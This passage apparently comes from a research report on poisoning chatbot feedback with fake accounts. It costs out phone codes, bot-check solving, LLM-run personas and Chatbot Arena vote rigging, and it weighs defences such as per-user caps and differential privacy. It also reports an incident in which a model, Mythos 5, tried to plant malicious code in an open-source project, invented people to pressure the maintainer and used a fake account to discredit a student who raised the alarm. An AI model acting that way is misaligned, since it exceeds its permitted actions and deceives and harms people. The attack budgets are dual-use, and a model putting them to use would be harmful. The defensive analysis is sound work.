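A bot check can raise either the price of opening an account or b, the price of each rating. Attackers have long been able to pay people to solve visible puzzles. Their software sends the puzzle to a service, a worker types the answer, and the software enters it on the original site. By 2010 this trade was large enough for Motoyama and colleagues to study it as an economic activity.

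Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that human workers solved 1,000 puzzles for 70 cents. In the kettle example, bot checks at an assumed 9 cents per rating raised the total cost from $210 to $300. At the 2014 price, 1,000 checks would have raised it to only $210.70. Honest users would also have had to solve a puzzle for every rating, and many would presumably have stopped rating answers.

That price is more than a decade old and applies only to puzzles that an attacker can send to a paid worker. When a site uses a hidden risk score based on a visitor's behavior, there is no puzzle for a worker to solve, although software that imitates human behavior may be able to pass the check.

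### Enforcement and prices

Phone verification would be a stronger defense if companies or governments could make numbers more expensive for attackers. Google's experience is the clearest sign that this can happen. Thomas and colleagues reported that the market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40% while fraudsters relied heavily on free internet numbers, then recovered after Google penalized sign-ups from the internet phone providers that fraudsters abused most. The timing suggests that Google's action worked, though other things may have changed too. Accounts sold for as little as 8.5 cents, so the price changed by only a few cents per account.

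A 2025 Russian law prohibited registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September vendors had suspended codes for Russian numbers. But vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. An attacker who didn't care which country a number came from could have replaced an 8-cent Russian code with a 10-cent British one.

Police can also seize the equipment. On October 10, 2025, officers in Latvia raided a SIM-bank business in an operation called SIMcartel, with support from the European police agency Europol. The Latvian State Police's press release *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”* reports that police seized 1,200 SIM boxes holding 40,000 cards. The business offered numbers from more than 80 countries for over 160 online services. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and five servers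 taken down.

Latvian police estimate that customers had created about 50 million accounts through the service, and The Record gives the authorities' figure as more than 49 million. The 40,000 seized cards would have produced only 6.4 million if each had opened one account at each of 160 services. The business must have replaced its cards several times, opened several accounts per number at the same service, or both. For a business that replaces its cards regularly, losing one set is probably less damaging than losing its servers, its websites and the people who run them.

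The data in the Science study end in July 2025, before the raid, so they can't show whether removing such a large supplier raised prices. There were other suppliers. An investigation described in TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service* found 94 SIM-farm installations in 17 countries, linked by shared software from Belarus. SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors in the Cambridge study, may also have closed. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026) dates the closure to late December 2025, but Twoline is a rival seller, so this needs confirmation. The Cambridge index records prices daily, so researchers could compare prices in the weeks before and after both the raid and the reported closure.

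Britain's ban on SIM farms is newer still. Parliament passed it in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The University of Cambridge dates the legislation to April 2025, but the government only confirmed its plan that month, as ISPreview's *UK Government Confirms Europe-first Ban on SIM Farms* (2025) reported. The ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards, unless the owner has a legitimate reason. The government planned for it to take effect six months after the bill became law. Courts in England and Wales can fine offenders any amount, while the fine in the rest of the UK is £5,000.

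The average British price of 10 cents therefore dates from before the ban. In September 2026 Russian and Chinese companies were still offering temporary UK numbers, according to ChinaTechNews. A ban on possessing the devices in Britain does not apply to a British SIM card plugged into a SIM bank abroad. Stop Scams UK describes a different approach, the Blocked SIMs project, in which phone companies, online platforms and banks share information to find and disrupt abuse of pay-as-you-go UK numbers. The project may be more effective against foreign sellers, because a British phone company can presumably switch off its own SIM card wherever it is.

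## Fake users run by language models: surveys and bot checks

After opening an account with a phone number, an attacker has to write prompts, read the answers and use the account often enough that it looks like a customer's. Attackers used to choose between simple software, which could click but not hold a conversation, and people, who had to be paid. In surveys, the fake respondents were often people. The survey researcher Leib Litman, whose work features in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

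A language model can now do much of the work of running fake users. Online surveys provide the best measurements of how well it does this and at what cost. They resemble user feedback in that strangers sign up and give opinions, which somebody then adds up.

### An automated survey respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that takes online surveys by itself and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). One part reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating a person's mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests, that decides what to answer. For each survey, the program draws a random persona with an age, education, income, home state and party, and it records the model's answers to keep its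 later answers consistent.

Westwood gave the model 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). It also hid abilities that would have shown it was not human. When a question called for something few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution, the model declined 97.7% of the time. It named 30% of state capitals correctly when its persona had not finished high school, compared with 95.5% when its persona had a postgraduate degree. Overall, it still named more capitals correctly than a typical person would.

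When Westwood added a single instruction telling the model to favor Republicans, support among its personas for the Republican in a hypothetical 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97%. An instruction to favor Democrats lowered it to 1%. The personas still reported roughly the same mix of party membership, so a pollster who checked only the sample's party balance would not have noticed the manipulation.

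Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. As in the kettle example, the attacker only has to overcome the existing lead. It would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Each response cost about 5 cents to produce, and a typical survey pays $1.50, so the attacker could profit.

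The 99.8% figure is based mostly on answers that Westwood took straight from the language model. To save time, he left out the part of the program that imitates a person's mouse and keyboard. He also didn't try to enroll fake people in a survey panel, the pool of registered respondents that a survey company draws on. The experiment therefore shows that the answers no longer reveal a model, but it doesn't show whether the typing or the account would.

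### What survey companies can still detect

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account active on a managed panel, where the company compares devices, past answers and behavior across all its respondents. PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of its authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The objection still seems right, and it also applies to an AI company, which can see an account's devices and history as well as its latest rating.

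Some survey companies ask more of participants than an AI company could. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes a panel that accepts only US mobile numbers from paid carriers, compares people's details with public records such as the voter file, and limits how many surveys each person takes. A chatbot company could copy the phone rule and the limit, but it would have a harder time persuading people to give enough personal details for a voter-file match before they can rate an answer.

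Evidence is mixed on how many survey respondents are AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the team concluded that it had probably caught old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not check its detection tool.

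In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into one survey. They gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms, then kept the five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, that share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% for respondents from Mechanical Turk. Some of the platform respondents who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers, not AI agents.

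The most effective test flagged answers typed too quickly or evenly, or with too few keystrokes. On its own, it caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. Another test hid text on the page that only software would read, with an instruction to give an unlikely answer. Zhang and colleagues used an extended version of Westwood's prompt with commercial agents, not Westwood's own program. Westwood has withheld the scripts that imitate human data entry, so it is still unclear whether they would pass the typing test.

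The designer knew the tests and could practice on the survey until the agent passed. No test caught the final version, though it did not attempt the one that relied on a commercial bot check. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Nobody could make money this way, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but someone who wants to change a result doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 10 to 52 responses in Westwood's polls would cost between $62 and $324.

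Secrecy therefore matters a lot, and an AI company can maintain it more easily than a survey company. A survey fraudster can tell whether a fake response was accepted by whether the payment arrives. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs up sees the same screen whether the company counts the rating or ignores it, so it is much harder to practice getting past the checks.

The typing test would work poorly for chatbot feedback, because a rating is a click and honest people often paste text into chatbots. Pasting is common even in surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. An AI company could use typing as one signal among several, but would lose a lot of honest feedback if it excluded everyone who pasted.

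### Bot checks

Attackers can get past a website's bot check by paying a solving service or, now, by letting an AI agent operate the browser. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tried seven services and eight agents on test websites protected by four widely used checks.

The seven services passed visible puzzles almost every time, except for one that passed the harder version of a puzzle called hCaptcha only 58% of the time. Five of the services did not offer hCaptcha at all. The seven did much worse on Google's reCaptcha v3, which gives each visit a hidden risk score instead of showing a puzzle. Their success rates on it ranged from 0 to 63% and averaged 23%.

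Solutions to bot checks cost between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000. At the highest price, one solution costs half a cent, or about 2 cents per successful check at a success rate of 23%. A hidden score is a better defense than a puzzle and easier on honest users, but it adds very little to an attacker's costs if the website allows repeated attempts.

Whether reCaptcha v3 accepted an AI agent depended on the browser and the Google account signed in to it. Agents with a fresh browser or a newly created account failed every time. The same agents passed when they used Chrome with an established account and a history of ordinary use. Agents completed the login 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the language model, but every completed login passed the check. Cloudflare's Turnstile, another check that usually needs no puzzle, responded to how an agent operated the browser and did not require an established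 account.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that an established account makes passing the check a one-time expense, because an attacker can reuse the account. Reuse helps less when the attacker needs hundreds of separate accounts. If 200 new customers all arrive from one browser, an AI company has an obvious reason to discount their feedback. The attacker would then need many established browsers and Google accounts, at an unknown cost. It is also unclear how well AI companies' own sign-up checks would have worked, since the experiment used test sites with standard settings.

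Perplexity's Comet agent refused to log in to the test sites, and two of the nine models that Westwood asked directly about being human did not hide that they were AI. Such refusals probably stop casual attackers, but a determined one can switch to another model.

### Fake accounts outside surveys

In 2023 the researchers Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described an early case on social media, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts called fox8 that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, which included the words "as an AI language model". The network would have been much harder to find if its operator had filtered out such messages.

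In July 2026 a model created fake accounts without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking exercise with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a separate fake account to discredit the student.

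It is hard to tell from this case how often this happens. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of them were part of one long effort by a single agent. It is also unclear what the model thought it was doing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

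The incident does show that a current model can open accounts, give them different personalities and use them together toward one goal. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts left over from an earlier run. The attempt failed because people looked at the code. Someone could also read the conversation behind a thumbs up on a chatbot's answer, but with a million ratings, people would read hardly any of those conversations.

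### A budget for 200 ratings

These prices can be used to estimate the cost of submitting the 200 malicious ratings used in most of the MIT experiments. Suppose an AI company offers free accounts, verifies phone numbers, runs a bot check at sign-up and ignores ratings from accounts less than a month old. The attacker uses US phone numbers and has a language model run every account.

| Expense | Unit price and basis | One rating per account | Ten ratings per account |
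|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that must survive | – | 200 | 20 |
| Phone verification | 29 cents per account. Measured on other services: a 26-cent US code and a 90% success rate | $58.00 | $5.80 |
| Bot check | 2 cents per account. Measured on test sites: highest solver price, average success on a hidden score | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| A month of ordinary use | $1.50 per account. Assumed: 30 sessions. Measured for a survey: 5 cents per session | $300.00 | $30.00 |
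| Malicious ratings | 12 cents each. Assumed: 5 cents per attempt. Measured on GPT-5: 43% of attempts give the unwanted answer | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Accounts lost to detection | Assumed: half, after the attacker has paid for everything | $386.00 | $60.20 |
| Total | | $772.00 | $120.40 |

The total leaves out the cost of preparation (F in the cost formula). A week of a programmer's time could easily cost more than everything in the table. But F is falling as well. The designer of the agent that evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An attacker can also reuse their software in later campaigns.

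The month of ordinary use is the largest expense and the least certain. Westwood notes that the cost per response approaches zero for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. If sessions were free, the attack would cost $124 with one rating per account, nearly all of it for phone numbers. If every session needed an agent as careful as the $6.23 one, the same attack would cost about $81,000, or $13,000 with ten ratings per account. These figures are surely too high for short chats, because the $6.23 agent had to complete a long survey full of traps. Still, the range suggests that a company can raise the cost of an attack more by making fake behavior expensive to sustain than by adding a few cents to the price of phone codes.

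Limiting each account to one rating instead of ten adds about $650 to the attacker's bill in the table. The real difference could be smaller, since an account that gives ten ratings in favor of the same false claim is easier to spot than one that gives a single rating. If the company caught 90% of the accounts with ten ratings, the attacker would have to open 200 of them and submit 2,000 ratings, which would cost about $602.

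These sums buy 200 counted ratings, which may or may not be enough to change a commercial model. If the company trained on only a random tenth of its ratings, 200 counted ratings would cost $7,720 at one rating per account, which is a small advertising budget for a kettle manufacturer.

### What a language model makes cheaper

A simple script could always click a thumbs up, but a language model can also easily fake the rest of an account's activity. It can ask about recipes on Monday and a tax form on Thursday, and keep up the persona of a retired nurse for weeks. It can also phrase the malicious prompts differently each time. When Westwood's personas answered the same open questions about politics, the average similarity between their answers was only about 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical. Searching for copied text works well against crude bots but would find little in answers this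 varied.

Using AI doesn't make phone numbers or payment cards cheaper for an attacker. Phone numbers are a minor expense in the budget only because verification codes are so cheap. Requiring the $20 credential from the kettle example would add $8,000 to the version with one rating per account, since the attacker would have to buy 400 credentials to have 200 left.

A check that requires a person to be physically present, such as a face scan or an in-person visit, also resists automation, but it shows only that a person was there at the time. Westwood points out that in surveys, the person who passes an identity check may not be the one who answers the questions. Someone could verify an account honestly and then rent it to an attacker who uses a model to run it.

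Attackers can't shorten a one-month minimum account age, but they can age 400 accounts during the same month. The minimum therefore delays the whole campaign once, however many accounts are in it. The delay gives the company time to catch the accounts, and could spoil an attack that has to work by a certain date, such as election day.

### Models on the defender's side

AI companies can use language models too, to read the conversations behind suspicious ratings, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest party controlled several of the sellers and passed off poor cars as good ones. Whenever a fake seller's reputation fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the dishonest party replaced it with a new seller whose reputation started at 0.8.

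In a test with six fake sellers, Karten and colleagues told the buyers to compare each car's price and description with the seller's reputation. This cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%, with about as much trading as before. New sellers started with a reputation of 0.8, which made the fraud easier because a cheat gained by starting over with a new account. A company can remove that gain by giving new accounts a low contributor weight, but feedback from honest newcomers then counts for less too.

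False alarms are a bigger problem at an AI company's scale than in the kettle example. A filter with the 2.4% error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person would discard 24,000 of a million honest ratings to catch at most 200 malicious ones. That would be a terrible way to decide which accounts to close, but it may be acceptable for choosing training data, because people lose very little when the company ignores their thumbs up.

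Westwood warns that harder tests tend to exclude people with less education and non-native speakers of the survey's language. If user feedback were filtered in a similar way, the model would be trained more on the preferences of everyone else.

The company's main advantage is that it sees all the accounts together. A language model can make 200 conversations read like the work of 200 people, but the accounts' ratings still have to favor the same claim, and the company can search for groups of accounts that share this pattern.

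## Limiting what one user can contribute: Google's keyboard models

A company can limit an account's influence without first deciding whether the account is fake. Google does something like this in Gboard, its keyboard app, which suggests the next word while someone types. It trains the models behind these suggestions on what people type on their phones, and limits how much any one phone can change them. The limit is meant to protect privacy by keeping the models from memorizing one person's messages, but it also reduces how much one phone can do to poison them.

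### From one phone to a shared model

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty of these models. In each round of training, Google's server sent the current model to at least 6,500 phones that were charging and on an unmetered network. Each phone trained its copy on text its owner had typed, then subtracted the old model from the new one. The result, called an update, is a list of a few million numbers, one for each number in the model.

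The phone then clipped the update, which means shrinking it if it was too large. The size of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With a maximum size C, the phone multiplied every number in the update by

min(1, C ÷ size)

Google found that a clipping limit, C, of about 5 worked well. Clipping at 5 left an update of size 3 unchanged and shrank one of size 20 to a quarter of its size. Clipping preserves an update's direction, so a malicious phone could still choose which way to push the model, but only up to the limit.

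Clipping limits a phone's contribution only within a single round, so a phone that joined every round could push the model in the same direction thousands of times. Google therefore put a timer on each phone that kept it out of training for 48 to 144 hours after it took part.

Finally, the server added up the updates, added random noise and used the average to change the model. The noise had a standard deviation of 7 × C, or about 35, so it would usually be larger than one phone's largest possible push of 5. But pushes in the same direction add up while the noise stays the same, so ten phones in one round could reach 50 and 200 could reach 1,000. An attacker would struggle to get 200 phones into one round when the server picks 6,500 out of millions, but could spread them over many rounds.

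So much noise would ruin a model if it kept accumulating. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) explain that the server can cancel some of the noise from earlier rounds in later ones. A better way of cancelling noise improved one production model's privacy measure from 0.52 to 0.24.

That measure is called zCDP, and a lower value means that one phone's data can affect the result less. These are some of the settings that Xu and colleagues published for next-word models:

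| Model | Rounds | Timer | Most rounds any phone joined | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 48 hours | 8 | 1.86 |
| English (US) | 2,800 | 48 hours | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 144 hours | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 144 hours | 3 | 0.35 |

Portugal has the weakest guarantee because Google could draw on only about 830,000 phones there, so the same phones had to take part more often. An AI company would have the same problem if it wanted to limit each user's influence on its answers in a language with few speakers, such as Icelandic.

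The limits made little difference to honest users. People picked the new model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of an earlier US English model trained without the limits, and the new model's accuracy was 0.11% higher.

### Phones that break the rules

An attacker could bypass these limits by modifying the phone's software, because the phone did its own clipping and kept its own timer. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for "well-behaved clients". For two of the models, Google also used encryption that revealed only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects privacy further, but it would also prevent the server from detecting that 200 phones had sent nearly identical updates.

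Google has since moved the training to its own servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted text. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it, inside a protected part of the server's hardware. Because all of the private training now runs there, an altered phone should no longer be able to skip the clipping, although it can still upload invented text.

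The new system also spreads participation more evenly. In the old one, phones that were available more often were more likely to take part, which would have helped an attacker who kept many phones charging. For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads and used them all equally. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone had taken part more than 3 times, compared with a maximum of 8 under the old system. In a live test, the best new English model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one in use, with no noticeable change in how fast people typed or how often they corrected the suggestions.

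An AI company already receives ratings on its own servers, so it can enforce limits itself. The size of its models is a harder problem, because the largest model Daly and colleagues have trained this way has 10 million parameters, while even a small chatbot has billions.

### Three kinds of limit

Contribution bounding is any rule that limits one user's total effect on a trained model. For ratings, the simplest version is a per-user cap. A cap is easy to apply and explain, but it treats all ratings as equal. An attacker could use the whole allowance on evenly split prompts like those in the MIT experiments, where each rating has the most effect.

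Clipping directly limits one account's effect on the model. At each training step, a company could calculate the combined change that all of an account's ratings would make to the model, and shrink that change if it was too large. An account with a thousand ratings could then change the model no more in that step than an account with ten well-chosen ones. But a small change can still matter if it is in just the right direction, and clipping alone doesn't limit how the finished model behaves.

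User-level differential privacy does cover the finished model. It combines a limit on each user's contribution with random noise, so that training could plausibly have produced the same model without that user. In its basic form, it guarantees for every possible outcome that

probability with the user's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The outcome could be "the model recommends this brand of kettle". The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one user can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most 2.7. Most practical systems use a weaker form that adds a very small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side.

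The definition does not require the user to be honest, which is why it also limits poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on attacks. They measured how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants, and proved that an attacker who changes k items in the training data can reduce this distance by a factor of at most e^(kε). Reducing it by a factor of τ therefore takes at least

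(ln τ) ÷ ε

items, rounded up. To cut the distance to a tenth, an attacker needs at least 24 items at ε = 0.1 but only 3 at ε = 1. The same reasoning applies to users if the guarantee covers everything that one user contributes.

### What fake accounts do to the guarantee

The factor e^(kε) comes from adding the attacker's k accounts one at a time. Each account can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so together they can multiply it by up to e^(kε). The guarantee is meant to limit one user's influence, but the system has no way to link accounts that belong to the same user, so it limits each account separately.

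| Accounts run by the attacker | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Largest factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 200 | About 485 million | More than 10^86 |

Suppose that, without an attack, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that favors the manufacturer's kettle. With ten accounts at ε = 0.1, the manufacturer can raise this to at most 2.7%. At ε = 1, the bound is 22,000%, which doesn't limit the chance at all. To limit 200 accounts to the same 2.7-fold increase, a company would need an ε of 0.005. The usual methods add noise in proportion to 1 ÷ ε, so an ε of 0.005 would take 20 times as much noise as an ε of 0.1.

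Gboard's privacy guarantees are too loose to ensure much protection against poisoning, even by a single phone. For the models that re-rank suggested words, Xu and colleagues report an ε between 5.13 and 9.56, which allows one phone's data to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of between about 170 and 14,000. The guarantees also apply per device, so someone with two phones counts as two users.

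A loose bound leaves open the possibility that an attack will succeed, but doesn't show that it will. Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models and succeeded once they could change enough of the data, though the protection seemed stronger in practice than their theory predicted. In Gboard, clipping and the large number of honest users probably protect against a handful of malicious ones better than one would expect from the value of ε.

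Stronger privacy guarantees can make a chatbot learn less. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on school math problems. Five passes of ordinary training improved its test score by 7.88 points, while training with differential privacy at ε = 8, already a weak guarantee, improved it by only 2.05. The data set had only 7,473 problems, and differential privacy would probably reduce the improvement less with millions of examples.

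### Letting users vote between two models

Labiad and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose another way to limit what a model can learn from users. Their method makes small changes to a model, compares the changed version with the best one so far, and keeps the winner. Users could decide each comparison by majority vote. The training algorithm receives only the winner of each comparison, so 150 comparisons give it 150 bits of information, however many people voted.

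They proved that the probability of malicious votes changing the final model is at most

b × (2m + 1) ÷ √(2πs)

Here b is the number of comparisons, s is the number of votes in each, and m is the number of votes the attacker can alter in each. With 150 comparisons, a million votes in each and one altered vote, the bound is 150 × 3 ÷ 2,507, or about 18%. With ten altered votes it rises to 126%, which is too high to be informative. If each comparison had 100 million votes, the bound for ten altered votes would be about 13%.

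In the formula, m is the number of fake votes. If the company accepts only one vote per account in each comparison, m is also the number of fake accounts. Without that cap, one account could cast all m votes. Even with the cap, the bound is too weak to protect against a campaign of the size considered so far. With 200 fake accounts, every comparison would need about 58 billion votes for the bound to fall to 10%.

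The bound is pessimistic, however. It assumes that honest users are evenly split in every comparison, which is when a few votes matter most. If one version were clearly better, it would win anyway. The bound also counts any change to the final model as a success for the attacker, who may want something much more specific. The manufacturer wants a model that recommends its kettle, but it can only vote between the two versions on offer, which were produced by largely random changes.

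Under this bound, the number of votes an attacker needs grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so an attacker facing a hundred times as many voters needs about ten times as many votes. In the MIT experiments, the number needed stayed nearly constant. Labiad and colleagues did not test a poisoning attack or use real people's votes. In their experiments on math problems, 300 comparisons raised the model's score from 77.3% to 78.6%, so the method learns slowly.

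### Choosing a cap

A company that wants a per-user cap first needs to know how many ratings its users give. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of MovieLens, a public data set of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. That is an average of about 145 ratings each, but in data like this a few people typically contribute far more than the rest.

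Suppose an AI company has 100,000 honest users who gave 500,000 ratings in total. Of them, 60,000 gave 1 rating each, 25,000 gave 3, 12,000 gave 10, 2,900 gave 50 and 100 gave 1,000. The table shows how different caps would affect their ratings and an attacker who needs 200 counted ratings. The costs are based on the earlier budget, which assumed $1.81 to open and age an account, 12 cents per malicious rating, and half of everything lost to detection.

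| Cap per account | Honest ratings lost | Accounts that must survive | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | $52 |
| 50 | 19% | 4 | $62 |
| 10 | 43% | 20 | $120 |
| 3 | 64% | 67 | $291 |
| 1 | 80% | 200 | $772 |

A cap of 50 affects only 100 people but barely hinders the attacker. A cap of 1 makes the attack about 15 times as expensive but discards 80% of the honest feedback. On a topic where honest users disagree with the attacker, losing 80% of their ratings could also reduce the number of malicious ratings needed from 200 to 40, which would lower the cost of the attack under a cap of 1 from about $772 to about $154.

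If the company also wants differential privacy, the cap affects how much noise it must add. Amin and colleagues show this with a simple total. Let xᵢ be the number of ratings from user i and T the cap. The expected error in the total is at most

T ÷ ε + the sum of (xᵢ − T) over all users above the cap

The first part is noise, which must be large enough to hide a user who contributes the full T. The second is bias from the ratings that the cap removes. Raising T by one adds 1 ÷ ε to the noise and recovers one rating from each user still above the cap. Raising T is therefore worthwhile until only about 1 ÷ ε users are above it. At ε = 0.1, this puts the cap at about the tenth-largest contribution.

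In the example, the tenth-largest contribution is 1,000 ratings, so the cap that gives the most accurate private total would let the manufacturer submit all 200 of its ratings from one account. A company can't assume that a cap chosen for privacy will also do much against fake accounts.

Amin and colleagues also found that no choice of cap removes both the noise and the bias when training a model, even with unlimited data. A loose cap requires noise to hide the heaviest users, and a tight one makes the data less like what people contributed. They regard this bias as an error because very active users often behave differently from occasional ones. An AI company might choose to accept some of it, because without a cap 100 people in the example supply a fifth of all the feedback, and the company may not want them to have that much influence.

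*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard cap with weights. Similarly, a company with a cap of 10 could count all 50 of someone's ratings at a weight of 0.2 each, which keeps the variety of topics while giving the person no more total weight than 10 full ratings. It could also set a cap for each topic. Few honest people rate ten answers about kettles, but the manufacturer has to, unless it can find prompts on other subjects that have the same effect.

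The number of users changes, so a fixed cap may become outdated. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, sets a new cap each day based on the distribution of contributions per person. It calculates the cap privately so that the cap doesn't reveal anyone's activity.

### When accounts are cheap

If an account costs almost nothing, a cap that forces an attacker to use 200 of them still leaves the attack cheap. The table largely supports this objection to caps. Even under the strictest cap, the attack costs $772, or $124 if the month of ordinary use costs nothing, and any kettle manufacturer could afford that.

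But the cap also determines how effective every other defense is. The $20 credential adds $8,000 to the attacker's bill with a cap of 1, but only $800 with a cap of 10. With no cap, the attacker needs two credentials on average, which adds $40. Requiring an expensive credential without a cap is therefore about as ineffective as setting a cap when accounts are free.

To enforce a cap, the company must also know which ratings came from the same account. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a conflict between limiting contributions, which requires detailed records of who contributed what, and the privacy principle of keeping as little personal information as possible. Anthropic unlinks feedback from user IDs before using it, so it would need to keep at least a count for each account to enforce a cap across several training runs.

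It is unclear whether any AI provider has published a per-user cap on feedback. Google's published limits apply to typing data, not to ratings of a chatbot's answers. A provider may well have a cap and keep the number secret, because an attacker who knew it could work out how many accounts to buy.

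## Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena: logins, rate limits and statistical tests

AI companies publish little about how they handle suspicious ratings, but the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, publish much more. Researchers have also simulated attacks using the site's real voting records. The site, later called LMArena and now Arena, releases some of its votes publicly and gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, so a rigged vote could end up in training data as well as in the ranking.

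A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the ranking.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise matches. On the scale the site uses, which comes from chess,

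chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half their matches. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. The site's software calculates the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

Chatbot Arena's first protection against cheating was hiding the models' names. An AI company employee who can't tell which answer came from the company's model can only vote for it by luck.

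### Recognizing a model by its answers

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including some of the site's developers, showed in January 2025 that hidden model names are easy to uncover. Their paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, is also the source of the cost formula used so far.

The simplest way to identify a model was to ask it "Who are you?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own name or its maker's in 99% of replies, while Gemini 1.5 Flash never did. Most models revealed only their family, not their exact version. The site could easily block this method, and already discarded votes from conversations in which a model's name appeared.

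The second method was harder to block. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurred. With the best prompts, it could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model, for most models. Using only the length of an answer gave roughly 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Math questions and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well. Collecting the answers cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts in a category.

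A company that wants to promote its own model has the most obvious motive to rig votes and the easiest job. It can record every answer its servers send out and check whether the answer on the screen is among them, so it doesn't need a classifier.

Rankings of image generators have the same weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes how pictures from the same model form recognizable clusters, which an attacker can use to identify a favored model and vote for it.

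### Votes and interactions

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 users. The attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognized it and otherwise did not vote. The team counted the rigged votes and the interactions, meaning all the prompts the attacker submitted, with or without a vote.

| Model and change in rank | Votes already recorded for the model | Rigged votes | Interactions |
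|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), second to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
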